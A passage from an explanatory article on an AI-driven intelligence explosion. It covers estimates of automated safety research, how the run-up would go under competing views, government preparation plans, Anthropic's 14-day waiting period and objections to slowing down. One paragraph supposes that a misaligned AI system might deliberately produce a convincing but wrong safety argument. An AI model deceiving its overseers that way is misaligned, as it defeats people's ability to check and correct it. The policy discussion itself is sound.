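| Every AI researcher works on safety and adds as much as the first | 1.8 days |
| Only 1 in 100 works on safety | 6 months |
| All work on safety, but duplicate effort as much as in computer chess (λ = 0.39) | 4 months |
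| All work on safety, but experiments stay fixed and are hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | 2.5 years |

If only 1 in 100 works on safety and they also duplicate effort as much as in chess, they need about two years. Nobody has measured λ or σ for safety research, so the real figures could be very different. But six months would be a long time if AI capabilities research were going ten times as fast, because capabilities would advance as much as they now do in five years.

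People must also be able to trust the work. A million AI researchers could produce a convincing safety argument that is wrong, and a misaligned system might do so on purpose. Until people have a good way to check the results, adding more AI researchers may only add more to check. Human work before full automation could therefore be valuable mainly because it makes AI work usable sooner. If all the 1,000 people achieve is to make it usable a week sooner, they add 19,000 researcher-years of useful AI labour, almost four times what they supplied themselves.

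Some decisions can't be reversed with any amount of labour. A small group might use AI to seize control of a country before superintelligence exists. Nobody could then ask a superintelligent system to restore the old balance of power, because the group would control that system too. A developer also can't recall a dangerous open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Work to prevent such events is much harder to postpone than drug discovery, which a later researcher can do better.

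### What the run-up decides under each of the four positions

If Yudkowsky is right that one project will suddenly pull far ahead, the period before that is almost the only time when anyone outside the project can affect the outcome. If its system were flawed, no rival could contain it. But it may be hard to tell in advance which project will win, so developing safety methods that any project can use would be a better use of effort than helping one chosen project.

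If Hanson is right, people have longer to act. If many builders advance together, no single company's values or mistakes decide everything, and laws can develop along with the technology. Christiano, who expects a gradual transition, argues that the period before full automation could still have permanent effects through wealth. In that case, how widely people own the chips and companies matters more than who finishes first.

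The software-driven explosion that Eth and Davidson describe would run on chips that already exist. Whoever owned those chips at full automation would therefore own most of the AI workforce, which makes earlier decisions about chips especially important. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would take about 17 months. That would give governments enough time to carry out an emergency plan, but probably not enough to negotiate a treaty.

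If bottlenecks limit the acceleration, the period before full automation may last many years, because people will still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Any one year would then matter less, and people could correct more of their mistakes. Human research would also keep more of its value, since even a huge AI workforce achieves little without experiments.

### Proposals for preparing

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, give governments three priorities. The first is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses in its own research or don't specify what the company must report. Companies could disclose how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would also improve estimates of *r*. Independent evaluators could test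 systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as American inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants.

The second priority is to develop ways to steer and slow an explosion. Governments could require certain safety measures before a company continues, or limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs, and pay for safety research through prizes or grants of compute. They could also run war games and develop ways to verify international agreements.

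The third is to prepare for the effects. Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control. They also suggest requiring the government's AI systems to obey the law and giving citizens AI tools to detect and challenge official abuses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider starting the explosion sooner. If researchers found more of the easy software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find all at once, and the fastest period might be less extreme. But this would leave less time before the explosion, and it would help only if the early improvements used up a large share of the possible software gains.

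### Calls to slow down

In his September essay, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted these standards to become mandatory and to be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also called on governments to make international coordination a top priority and on companies to direct more of their automated research towards safety.

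Kahn reports that OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki says the company focuses on self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make greatly accelerated research the right choice for the field as a whole.

Amodei has proposed a more detailed plan. His September essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

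Anthropic has started to make itself wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

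A waiting period sets a minimum length for each cycle of AI development. If a cycle takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it only about 15 per cent longer. If automation cuts the cycle to two weeks, the same wait doubles it, and a 90-day wait makes it more than seven times as long. The rule would therefore have the most effect when research is fastest. However, Anthropic's rule covers only its most advanced models, so older ones can keep doing research during the wait.

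Some critics want much more. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, calls for immediate limits on self-improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate".

### Objections to slowing down

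A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. If it is eight weeks ahead and waits six, it has two weeks left. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* argues that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the heads of rival companies now favour one. A law would solve this problem within one country, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably need an international agreement to avoid helping countries that did not slow down.

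Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking cooperation with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at its release, so that lead could cover one six-week delay but not a series of them, unless chip restrictions also slow Chinese developers.

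Delay also harms people who need what AI could provide. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A six-week wait does little harm by comparison, but repeated delays could lead to many deaths if they don't make AI safer.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful AI to protect themselves from other AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed response to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Defenders could start by repairing critical systems with existing models. They would need better models if attackers were about to get them, so the argument is much stronger when rivals refuse to slow down.

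Finally, a government could abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let it hold back every company except a favourite. Officials with the power to pause research jobs in data centres could use it against a political opponent. A fixed waiting period for every company above a published threshold would leave officials less discretion than case-by-case approval. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those protections would make it harder for a president to exempt a favoured company from all the rules, but would not stop the president from slowing its rivals.
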